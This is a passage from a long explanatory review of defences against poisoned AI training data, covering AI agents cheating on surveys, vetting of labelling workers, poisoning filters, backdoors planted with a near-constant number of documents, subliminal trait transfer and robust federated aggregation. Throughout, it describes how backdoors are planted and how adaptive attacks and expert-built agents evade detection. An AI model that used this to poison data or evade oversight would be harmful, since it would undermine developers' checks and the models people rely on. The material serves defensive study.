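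On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed the tests ranged from 6% on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with researchers, to 41% in a sample from Amazon Mechanical Turk. These shares include people whom the tests flagged by mistake. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people online, as they did in person, then about 3.7% of the Prolific respondents were agents, and nearly four in ten of the flagged responses came from people. By the same calculation, about 40% of the Mechanical Turk sample were agents, and very few of the flagged responses came from people. The Prolific sample may also have contained no agents, since its 6% failure rate was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person.

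A study that Prolific paid for found much less AI use. As Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports, it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The participants all had high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference. Westwood declined to take part, citing Prolific's financial interest and the fact that outsiders can't examine its detection tool. The two studies disagree on the amount but both found by far the most suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk, so a developer's choice of platform may matter more than any test it adds afterwards. (Mechanical Turk announced that it would take no new customers from the end of July 2026.)

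Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that would evade the tests. All six agents whose designers didn't know the tests failed. One agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey, was never caught on the tests it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for people, so a limit on fast answers would not have stopped it. It cost $6.23 to run, for a survey that paid $1. That cost would deter fewer cheats in expert labelling, where a task can pay much more.

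These tests are of limited help with preference labels. A worker who clicks on answer A or answer B types nothing, so the most effective test has nothing to measure unless the developer also asks for written reasons. The tests may also miss a person who gets the answers from a chatbot and then clicks on them. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, point out that software for detecting AI text can't check multiple-choice answers, because they contain no text. They add that workers who copy from similar chatbots will usually agree with one another, sometimes more than careful people do. A developer who keeps the workers with the highest agreement could therefore keep the chatbot users and dismiss the people who read both answers. The paper's remedy, a form of peer prediction, gives workers no credit for agreement that a chatbot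 could have produced.

### Spam at a data-labelling company

Many AI developers leave vetting to a labelling company. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. The project was supposed to employ experts, often with advanced degrees, but a former manager told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees or ran background checks. The documents describe workers who sent in gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Many were paid anyway because there were too few reviewers to catch them, and some whom Scale AI removed came back by using a VPN to disguise their location. The same manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one batch.

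Scale AI rejected the story as full of inaccuracies and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached a customer. No outside party has measured how much spam got through to Google, so the reports are evidence of failed vetting, not of a damaged model. Separate Scale AI documents obtained by Business Insider give the account some support, since they include spreadsheets that mark individual workers as "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. OpenAI, which had found some of InstructGPT's workers through Scale AI, began phasing out its work with the company in June 2025. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reports that this came days after Meta had invested billions in Scale AI.

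The returning workers show why identity checks matter even when a developer can judge the answers well. A ban only works if the person can't open another account. Duplicate accounts also undermine agreement checks, since one person with five accounts can look like five workers who agree. But an identity check at registration doesn't reveal who does the work later. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts.

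### Whom the checks wrongly exclude

Agreement checks penalize careful people with unusual tastes the most. Suppose a worker sincerely sides with the minority on every pair that splits people 70 to 30. This worker never agrees with an expert who picks the popular answer, while somebody who clicks at random agrees half the time. A developer who dismisses the workers with the lowest agreement would lose the careful one first, and the reward model would then overestimate the strength of the majority's preference.

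Tests like InstructGPT's can also exclude good candidates by chance. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A candidate who agreed with them that often would be as good as a colleague, but would probably fail a test of 100 comparisons with a strict 75% pass mark. OpenAI avoided some of these exclusions by treating its pass mark as a guideline.

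Self-consistency monitoring doesn't penalise people for unusual tastes, but it can penalise them for being indecisive. A worker who reads every pair closely but is torn over a fifth of them has a $\delta$ of 0.2 and gives the same answer twice 90% of the time. That is almost the same rate as the worker in the table who pays attention 80% of the time. The rule that allows one change in 40 pairs would flag this careful worker about 92% of the time. To avoid this, the developer would first need to find out how often careful people change their minds about those pairs.

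Crude identity rules exclude far more people at once. According to Landymore, Scale AI's memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing workers from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes every honest worker in those countries, while a cheat can use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere. It can also exclude viewpoints that a developer needs. Of the 19 InstructGPT workers who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The documents that TechRepublic describes also list workers whom Scale AI had "mistakenly banned".

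Checks for AI use carry a similar risk for people who write in a second language. Researchers who look for suspiciously smooth prose will also catch workers who wrote their own answers and had a chatbot correct the grammar. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 22 of 120 respondents considered this acceptable. Poor English can arouse suspicion too. The Association for Psychological Science reports that many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. These people were often ineligible for the surveys they took, but a developer who treats broken English as a sign of a bot will also reject honest workers.

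Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that more than 16% of the people they tested in person failed some of the 12 original tests. Without the in-person testing, a developer could have mistaken those failures for the work of AI agents. Few developers test their checks on people they know to be honest, so most can't tell how many good workers they are turning away. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that researchers take an easier precaution by running the analysis both with and without the suspicious answers and reporting whether the result changes.

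## Screening data before it is used in training

A worker who passes every test can still submit a bad example, and much training data comes from people the developer never meets, such as people who write web pages. Developers therefore also run filters before training to remove examples that look wrong.

### What the common filters look for

Most filters for language-model data are designed to remove low-quality text rather than poisoned text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested the filters behind Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. A blocklist removes pages from known bad addresses, and simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A language filter keeps pages that are probably in English. A quality classifier, a small model trained to recognise good text, then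 scores the remaining pages and keeps only those above a threshold. Deduplication removes copies of the same page.

Graf and colleagues simulated what would happen to slanted text posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites. The filters removed most pages with comments, whether or not they contained poison. Of the pages whose planted comments reached the filters, 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. The detection rate was therefore 94.5%, but the false-positive rate was about 93%. Deduplication, which compared whole pages, made no difference.

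Other filters look for signs of tampering. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word. One filter flags examples with words that are much more common in the suspect dataset than in a reference dataset. The other is a language model that reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes and removes every example that matches any of those themes. Both found all the poisoned examples. On clean data, the word filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and the language model 7.8%.

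A filter can also examine how a model processes an example rather than its wording. The model turns each example into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and a small group of examples with unusual representations may be poison. Other filters use an example's gradient, which is the direction training on it would push the weights. Two examples with similar wording can have different gradients.

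Provenance filters rely on records of where an example came from, not on its content. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to text from pages where anyone can post, or comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. Such a filter can exclude poisoned text that nobody would recognise by reading it, but it also excludes a lot of legitimate text and depends on accurate records.

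### ProtegoFed: poison scattered among honest participants

Federated learning makes filtering harder because no single party sees all the data. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations that jointly train an adapter for a language model on questions and answers from their users. A malicious user can give poisoned examples to several organisations, even though all of them follow the rules. The main experiment had 25 organisations, and 10% of each one's examples were poisoned.

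If every participant has some poisoned data, the server can't reject all of the affected participants without losing everyone. Comparing the updates doesn't help much either, because they all carry the backdoor and none stands out. On one dataset, a simple backdoor had an attack success rate of 98% without any defence, and five aggregation checks left it between 90% and 98%.

Each organisation could filter its own data, but often has too little of it to see a pattern. In three of the four datasets, each organisation had only 200 examples, 20 of them poisoned. When ten organisations separately ran GraCeFul, an earlier gradient filter, it found between 47% and 79% of the poisoned examples.

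ProtegoFed lets the organisations help one another without sharing examples. It uses the fact that a typical backdoor teaches the model to give one fixed response whenever the trigger appears. This is simpler to learn than the answers to many different questions, and it leaves a recognisable pattern in the gradients. The method runs once, before training starts:

1. Each organisation computes the gradient of every example for a small part of the adapter in the model's last layer. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a mixture of slow and fast waves. Poisoned and clean examples are easier to tell apart in this form.
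2. It compresses each transformed gradient to two numbers, so that every example becomes a point on a plane. Two clustering methods sort the points into groups, and the organisation uses whichever result has the clearer separation. If the groups are poorly separated, it treats all its examples as clean.
3. It averages the uncompressed transformed gradients in its largest group and sends this average, called a centroid, to the server.
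4. The server clusters the 25 centroids, averages those in the largest group and sends the result back to everyone. This step leaves out organisations whose own largest group was mostly poison.
5. Each organisation adds the global centroid to its own data as one more point, clusters again, and trains only on the examples in the same group as that point.

Zhao and colleagues tested four attacks on four question-answering datasets. ProtegoFed found every poisoned example in 14 of the 16 combinations, 99.4% in another and 92% in the last. The attack success rate fell to zero in all 16. The paper doesn't give false-positive rates, but its other figures imply that the filter removed at most about 3% of the clean examples. When none of the data was poisoned, filtering lowered the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. The whole procedure took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of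 the training time.

The filter was less precise with some other models. In a test of nine models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, it always found at least 94.8% of the poisoned examples, but with the smallest model it also removed roughly 9% of the clean ones.

The global centroid matters most when some organisations have far more poisoned data than others. In one experiment, 40% of the organisations had 10% poisoned data and the other 60% had 70%. One attacker had poisoned half of the heavily poisoned organisations, and a second attacker had poisoned the other half. Organisations found 11% of the poisoned data when they worked alone and 99% when they used the global centroid. This worked because the mostly clean organisations, though a minority, formed the largest group with similar data. The method fails when a single kind of poison dominates everywhere.

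Zhao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that made the poisoned gradients look more like clean ones. ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poison, and about three quarters of the examples it removed were clean. However, the attack worked on fewer than 1% of triggered inputs even without a filter. This suggests that evading the filter weakens the backdoor, although the filter's designers chose the attack. The four main attacks all made the model add the same sentence to its answers, so the results don't show how well the filter would find poison that doesn't produce a fixed response, such as poison that gives the model a general bias.

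A malicious organisation can skip the filter and send the server a false centroid. Even when 40% of the organisations did this, the honest ones found more than 99% of the poison in their own data. But the malicious ones could still send backdoored updates, so Zhao and colleagues recommend combining ProtegoFed with an aggregation check.

### Why a small share of poison can be enough

Even a good filter misses some poisoned data, so a developer needs to know how much a model can tolerate. Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. If that were true, poisoning would become harder as datasets grow.

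Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Into the training text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

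The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to accept harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may offset the dilution of poisoned data in pretraining, but it can't explain this result, because the model's size stayed the same.

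Guaranteeing that a large share of the data is clean is therefore weak protection. The largest models in the study trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if a developer could guarantee that 99.999% of this text was clean, the rest could hold about 1,500 poisoned documents of the length used in the study.

A filter that removes a share $d$ of poisoned documents does raise the number an attacker must supply. For 250 to get through, the attacker needs about

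$$\frac{250}{1-d}$$

documents. This is 2,500 for a filter that catches 90% and 25,000 for one that catches 99%. The calculation assumes that the attacker can't predict which documents will pass. If they can, they may need hardly more than 250.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours they trigger as low-stakes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from secretly leaking data, and that the largest frontier models are much bigger than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

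Later work supports the result for other simple backdoors. Bowers, Ali and colleagues found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) that a small, constant number of examples could plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, however large the training set was. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attack success rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights. That backdoor also produced a fixed piece of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether complex behaviour is as easy to plant.

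When Draganov and colleagues gave a model a general bias in favour of a religion, however, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This may be because clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger and so do not counteract it, whereas every clean example counteracts a general bias. If so, adding clean data would help against bias but do little against backdoors.

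### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can remove poisoned data only if it can measure some difference between that data and clean data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, an effect that leaves almost nothing for a filter to detect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it may now say that it loves cats.

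Harmful traits can pass to the student in the same way. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that students imitate the teacher's internal activations (the values a network computes as it reads) rather than broader meanings. Reading the data is therefore of little use, and language models could not identify the animal from the numbers when Cloud and colleagues asked them to.

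Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model that picked up a preference for wolves had mentioned them in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% with no instructions. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

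*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that some models seemed immune to subliminal learning, but small changes to the training method produced the effect in them too. One change was to train only the embedding matrix, the part of the model that turns words into numbers. A developer who sees no effect with one training method therefore can't assume that the dataset is safe with another.

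Draganov and colleagues produced a related effect with ordinary questions and answers, and it passed between unrelated models, such as from Google's Gemma to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The filters that had caught all of the standard backdoor found less than 6% of this poison, about the same as their false-positive rates on clean data. Even a language model that had been told the attack and its target did no better. Four filters that detect unusual internal representations did hardly better than removing a random tenth of the data. These tests were difficult for such filters because the biased teacher had written every answer in the dataset, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from.

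Hu and colleagues developed a check that looks for a pattern in the dataset as a whole. If a hidden instruction influenced the teacher's answers, then giving a model the same instruction should make those answers easier to predict. The check searches for the instruction $s$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\right]$$

where $x$ is a question in the dataset $D$, $y$ is the teacher's answer, and $p$ is the probability that the model would give this answer after receiving the instruction. With unlimited data, the teacher's true instruction gives the lowest possible value. Trying every possible text would take too long, so the method, SALVE, first finds a set of numbers that works like an instruction. It then asks the model to put these numbers into words, and builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

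SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists. An earlier method of the same type did so in seven runs, and seven other methods never did. Hu and colleagues then replaced part of the data with unrelated numbers, and SALVE still identified the animal whenever enough biased data remained to change the student. SALVE was less reliable when they created the teacher's bias by altering its activations instead of instructing it.

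SALVE also worked on preference labels. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 real answer pairs so that training on them made models more flattering or more malicious, although the pairs looked unrelated to either trait. For almost all the models they tested, at least one of three SALVE runs produced an instruction that clearly reflected the trait. Runs on randomly selected pairs almost never did. Developers can use SALVE to detect a problem with a dataset before training, but not to identify which examples to remove. Egan and colleagues' method can also recover an unknown trait, but it relies on changes in a model's weights, so it requires training on several of the teacher's datasets first.

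### When checking at the source can work

The case for checking data at the source rests on three premises:

1. The harm is visible in a single item.
2. The checker can see the item.
3. The contributor does not control the check.

If all three premises are true, a source check has a clear advantage over later checks, because the developer can remove the bad item, keep the rest and find out who sent it. This would apply, for example, to an odd trigger word in a file from a labelling company. The table applies the premises to each setting.

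| Setting | Harm visible in a single item | Checker can see the item | Contributor does not control the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Sometimes, as with an odd trigger word | The participant can; the server cannot | True for a participant's users, but not for the participant |
| RLHF crowdwork | Rarely, since an odd choice may be sincere | Yes | Yes, if the developer runs the check |
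| Community fine-tuning | Sometimes in the training data, rarely in the weights | The weights, but the data only if the volunteer shares them | True for the user's own tests, but not for the model card |
| Open-network training | Sometimes in the text, rarely in an update | The text, but not the computation | True for the text, but the contributor's machine does the training |

The first premise, that harmful data can be recognized one example at a time, is the weakest. Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that individually harmless examples can together teach a model dangerous knowledge, so a filter that judges each example separately can miss the attack. ProtegoFed and SALVE avoid this problem by looking for patterns across many examples. But the checker then needs access to a whole collection, or at least a summary of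 it, which makes the second premise, that the checker can see the data, harder to satisfy.

In federated learning, the server can't see the data, so participants have to run the filter themselves, and a malicious participant can skip it. Whether screening at the source works therefore depends on whom the developer distrusts. An honest hospital can check for false records entered by patients, but if the hospital itself might be malicious, the server has no comparable way to check its data.

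A developer that buys preference labels can search every prompt and answer for odd triggers, but it can learn little about a worker from a single choice. In the preference data that Hu and colleagues selected, every label could be an honest worker's choice. The harm came from which pairs they selected, so vetting the workers would not have prevented it.

When a volunteer publishes a dataset alongside an adapter on a model hub, users can filter the data, but the volunteer may have trained the adapter on something else. Someone would have to repeat the training to find out, and even that might not give exactly the same weights. Provenance records would be especially useful here, because a user who knows which model wrote the training data can avoid data from a suspect teacher without detecting the trait. But the record usually comes from the volunteer, so the third premise fails unless someone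 else can confirm the record.

The organiser of an open-network run chooses the training text and can filter it before any contributor receives it. This filter has the weaknesses described above, since the text often comes from the web and a few hundred documents may be enough for a simple backdoor. It also can't stop a contributor from training on different text and sending back the result. The organiser can only detect that by repeating some of the contributor's work or comparing it with what other machines send.

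## Checking updates as they are combined in federated learning

A federated server can't read its participants' data, but it can compare their updates with one another before using them. Plain averaging skips this comparison, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single bad participant can then control the result. Suppose four honest participants want to change one weight by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 4.1. A fifth who knows this total can make the average −3 by sending −19.1, and can do the same for every weight in the model at once.

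Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. In the example below, the fifth participant sends 8.0, which raises the mean to 2.42, more than twice the four honest participants' average of 1.025.

### Four robust rules

The median takes the middle value for each weight separately, here 1.1. As long as fewer than half the values are bad, the median stays within the range of the honest values.

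The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines it as

$$u_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

where $m$ is the number of participants, $\beta$ is the share of values removed at each end, and $U_k$ is the set of values left for weight $k$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the rule removes 0.8 and 8.0, and the other three values average 1.1.

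Norm clipping leaves every participant in the average but limits the length (norm) of each update, measured over all its weights together. If $\tau$ is the limit, the server replaces each update $\Delta_i$ with

$$\Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

For a single weight, an update's length is its absolute value. Clipping at a limit of 2 reduces 8.0 to 2.0 and lowers the mean to 1.22. Clipping keeps an update's direction, so if an attacker sent −8.0, it would become −2.0 and the mean would be 0.42.

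Krum selects one participant's entire update. Blanchard and colleagues first considered choosing the update closest to all the others, but two attackers can defeat that rule together: one sends an extreme update that shifts the centre of the group, and the other sends an update at the new centre. Krum therefore ignores distant updates. If there are $n$ participants and at most $f$ are bad, each update gets the score

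$$s(i) = \sum_{j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where the sum covers only the $n-f-2$ updates closest to update $i$. The lowest score wins. With five participants and one assumed to be bad, each update's score depends on its two nearest neighbours. For 1.1 these are 1.0 and 1.2, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The score of 0.8 is 0.13 and that of 8.0 is almost 94, so Krum also returns 1.1. A variant, Multi-Krum, picks several updates this way and averages them. (Computer scientists call arbitrary failures "Byzantine", and Krum was a Bulgarian ruler who fought the Byzantine Empire.)

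Krum comes with a proof that training still makes progress if three conditions hold. The number of participants must be greater than $2f+2$, where $f$ is the number of bad participants. Honest updates must be independent samples from the same distribution, and they must lie close to the true gradient, the direction that would improve the model fastest. By the formula from Blanchard and colleagues, honest updates can typically differ from the true gradient by up to 24% of its length when one of five participants is bad, but the limit is under 5% when ten of 100 are bad. Krum may still work beyond these limits, but without a guarantee.

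### FLTrust and FLAME

*FLTrust* (2020) gives the server a reference of its own. The server trains on a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and obtains an update $g_0$. It then measures the cosine similarity $c_i$ between $g_0$ and each participant's update $g_i$. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server combines the updates as

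$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(c_i)} \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(c_i)\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The fraction $\lVert g_0 \rVert / \lVert g_i \rVert$ gives every update the same length as the server's own, so nobody gains influence by sending a large one. If three participants have similarities of 1, 0.5 and −0.3, their shares in the result are two thirds, one third and nothing. The server leaves its own update out of the sum, because a small root dataset may not resemble the participants' data and would otherwise count too much.

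*FLAME* (2021) needs no clean data. It groups the updates by similarity, keeps a tight group that includes more than half of the participants, and discards the rest. The server then clips the updates it kept and adds random noise to the combined result to weaken any remaining backdoor. Because it filters first, it can add less noise.

### Why small, steady deviations get through

Suppose the attacker sends 1.2 instead of 8.0. An honest participant also sent 1.2, so comparing the values cannot identify the attacker. The median and trimmed mean are still 1.1, which is 0.075 above the honest average. Krum now returns 1.2, because it favors updates that are close to others and these two are identical. A shift of 0.075 has little effect in one round, but if the attacker repeats it for 100 rounds and nothing counteracts it, the total shift under the median is 7.5.

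*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows mathematically that some error has to remain. For the trimmed mean, leaving out constants and minor factors, the error is about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of bad participants, $m$ is the number of participants and $n$ is now the number of examples that each one holds. Recruiting more participants shrinks the second term but not the first. If 10% are bad and each participant has 100 examples, the first term stays at 0.01 however many people join. The paper also shows that no other method can do substantially better, so the error can't be blamed on a poorly designed rule.

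This matters most for backdoors, because honest data rarely contain the trigger and honest updates therefore do little to undo them.

### What the BackFed tests found

BackFed, the test suite by Dao and colleagues, contains 14 attacks and 17 defences. Nine of the defences are robust aggregation rules, and six are detectors, which try to identify and remove bad updates. One of the remaining two acts on the combined model, and the other acts on the participants' own training.

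In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 10% of the participants and could attack only in rounds when the server happened to select one of them. Each malicious participant added the trigger to 20 of every 64 training examples. The attack began after the model had learned its task and lasted 300 rounds. One set of tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 10 of 100 participants selected per round. Another used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 30 of 3,550 writers selected per round.

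The table shows results for plain averaging and five of the rules. The attack success rates are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack. A simple trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, while an optimised trigger is one that the attacker adjusts to the current model. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained with each rule when nobody attacks.

| Rule | Attack success, simple trigger, photographs | Attack success, optimised trigger, photographs | Attack success, simple trigger, handwriting | Accuracy without an attack, handwriting |
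|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 100% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 100% | 26.4% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 85.6% | 70.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 100% | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 68.2% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 60.8% | 0.2% | 27.9% |

The median, trimmed mean and norm clipping gave little protection against repeated small attacks, and the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. Dao and colleagues attribute the failures to the low share of poisoned examples, which made the bad updates hard to distinguish from honest ones. That doesn't explain why the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging. The size of the server's steps may be part of the reason, since they also found that the model learns a backdoor faster when the server takes larger steps.

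Krum and the robust learning rate both blocked the simple trigger. The robust learning rate, which reverses the change to a weight when too few participants agree on its direction, lowered accuracy on handwriting by 47 percentage points, leaving the model nearly useless. Krum lowered it by about seven points, but did far worse in a test by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants, where accuracy fell from 86.6% to 46.9%. Krum keeps only one update. Multi-Krum, which averages several, reached 86.2% in the same test.

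The rules did much better against crude attacks. In another test, the attackers took part in only one round and enlarged their updates to overwrite the model. The backdoor worked on photographs 99.4% of the time with plain averaging, 0.8% of the time with the trimmed mean and never with norm clipping. It still worked 75.8% of the time with Krum, because the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another.

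No detector worked well on both datasets. On photographs with the simple trigger, Multi-Krum found 83% of the bad updates, but only after Dao and colleagues had given it the number of bad updates in each round. FLAME found 11.5%, and only 4% of the updates it flagged were bad. Flagging at random would have done better, since roughly 15% of the updates in those rounds were bad. On handwriting, Multi-Krum found 26% and FLAME 69%. DeepSight, which inspects the submitted models for signs of a backdoor, did best on handwriting. It found 94% of the bad updates, but also flagged 26% of honest ones in rounds without an attacker.

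In one test on photographs, a detector called BackdoorIndicator flagged nearly every update. It caught 99.3% of the bad updates, but only 13.5% of the updates it flagged were bad. On handwriting, it wrongly flagged 99.1% of the good updates, and the model's accuracy fell to 61.3%.

### Distributed backdoors

Attackers can also divide a trigger among several participants, each of whom trains on only one piece. Earlier papers reported that this made backdoors stronger and harder to detect. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of such attacks and found that none had made the right comparison. The original study, for instance, compared four attackers who each had a piece with one attacker who had the whole trigger, so the advantage could have come from having more attackers.

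A series of 875 training runs separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of dividing the trigger among them. Going from one attacker to several raised the attack success rate in every setting, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. Dividing the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had been tuned equally well, and helped most when the pieces were far apart in the picture. In one experiment, a single attacker who contributed four times did nearly as well as four attackers. For a defender, the number of bad updates that reach the average therefore matters more than how the attackers divide the trigger.

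Lian and colleagues also tested four defences with four attackers among 100 participants. On two simple image datasets, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all kept attack success below 3%. On CIFAR-10, the whole trigger worked 9% of the time with Multi-Krum, 21% with FLTrust and 28% with FLAME. The divided trigger worked less often with all three, so dividing it didn't help the attackers evade these checks. Norm clipping with added noise did poorly again; the whole trigger worked 71% of the time.

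FLAME did much better in these tests than in those of Dao and colleagues, who measured an attack success rate of 84% on the same dataset. Dao and colleagues had ten attackers instead of four, and each poisoned a larger share of the data. The attackers in the newer tests also trained for three times as many passes as honest participants, which may have made their updates easier to spot. Because two careful benchmarks differ so much, a developer can't rely on a published figure without testing FLAME in their own setting.

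The review also notes that comparing individual updates is poorly suited to catching attackers who coordinate so that each update looks normal but the sum still has the effect they want. A check on the combined model could detect this, but such checks tend to lower accuracy or require clean data.

### When honest data look like an attack

In the worked example, the value 8.0 came from an attacker, but it could just as well have come from an honest hospital that treats a rare disease. The median, trimmed mean and Krum would still have removed it, along with the only evidence about that disease. Chen and colleagues point out that hospitals do differ in this way, because people with different illnesses choose different hospitals, and large hospitals tend to make fewer wrong diagnoses than small ones.

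Taking the median can also ignore the updates of a sizeable minority, even when those updates are moderate. Suppose three of ten participants need a weight to rise by 1, while the other seven have no use for it and send 0. The mean is 0.3, but the median is 0 in every round. This may be one reason using the median lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points on handwriting, where each writer supplies only some of the 62 characters.

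Some clustering methods always divide the updates into two groups and discard the smaller one. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this throws out honest updates even in a round without an attacker. Honest updates may also be scattered while the attackers' updates form a tight group that looks trustworthy. FLAME can discard almost half the updates in any round, and in the BackFed tests on handwriting it wrongly flagged 39% of honest updates when nobody was attacking.

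The people whose data the server rejects lose the most, because the finished model they receive has learned little from cases like theirs. This loss can barely change average accuracy. If a group supplies 2% of the test cases and accuracy for that group falls from 75% to 25%, overall accuracy drops by one percentage point. FLAME lowered average accuracy on handwriting by only about two points, but that average doesn't show whether the loss fell mainly on people with unusual handwriting.

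Two recent methods try to estimate how much honest updates vary. In *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), the server records how much updates normally differ during an opening phase and later rejects those outside the usual range. This only works if no attacker takes part in the opening phase. Zhang, Yang and colleagues assume that the server knows at least two participants to be honest. Their method uses these participants to find the honest group, then generates artificial updates along its edge so that nearby honest outliers can join it. Like FLTrust's root dataset, these references help only as far as they are representative. An honest hospital that resembles neither the early participants nor the trusted ones will still look like an attacker.

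### The conflict with secure aggregation

The median, Krum, FLTrust and FLAME all require the server to see each update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every masked update looks random, but the masks cancel out in the sum. In the worked example, the server would learn only that the five values add up to 12.1, the same total that five honest participants would produce if each sent 2.42.

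Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, seven support secure aggregation and three offer a robust rule such as Krum. Two, IBM FL and Flower, have both. But an operator can't simply switch on both, because ordinary Krum needs the distances between individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

Cryptography can resolve part of this conflict through zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. Applied to updates, the method works roughly as follows:

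1. Each participant clips its own update to the permitted length.
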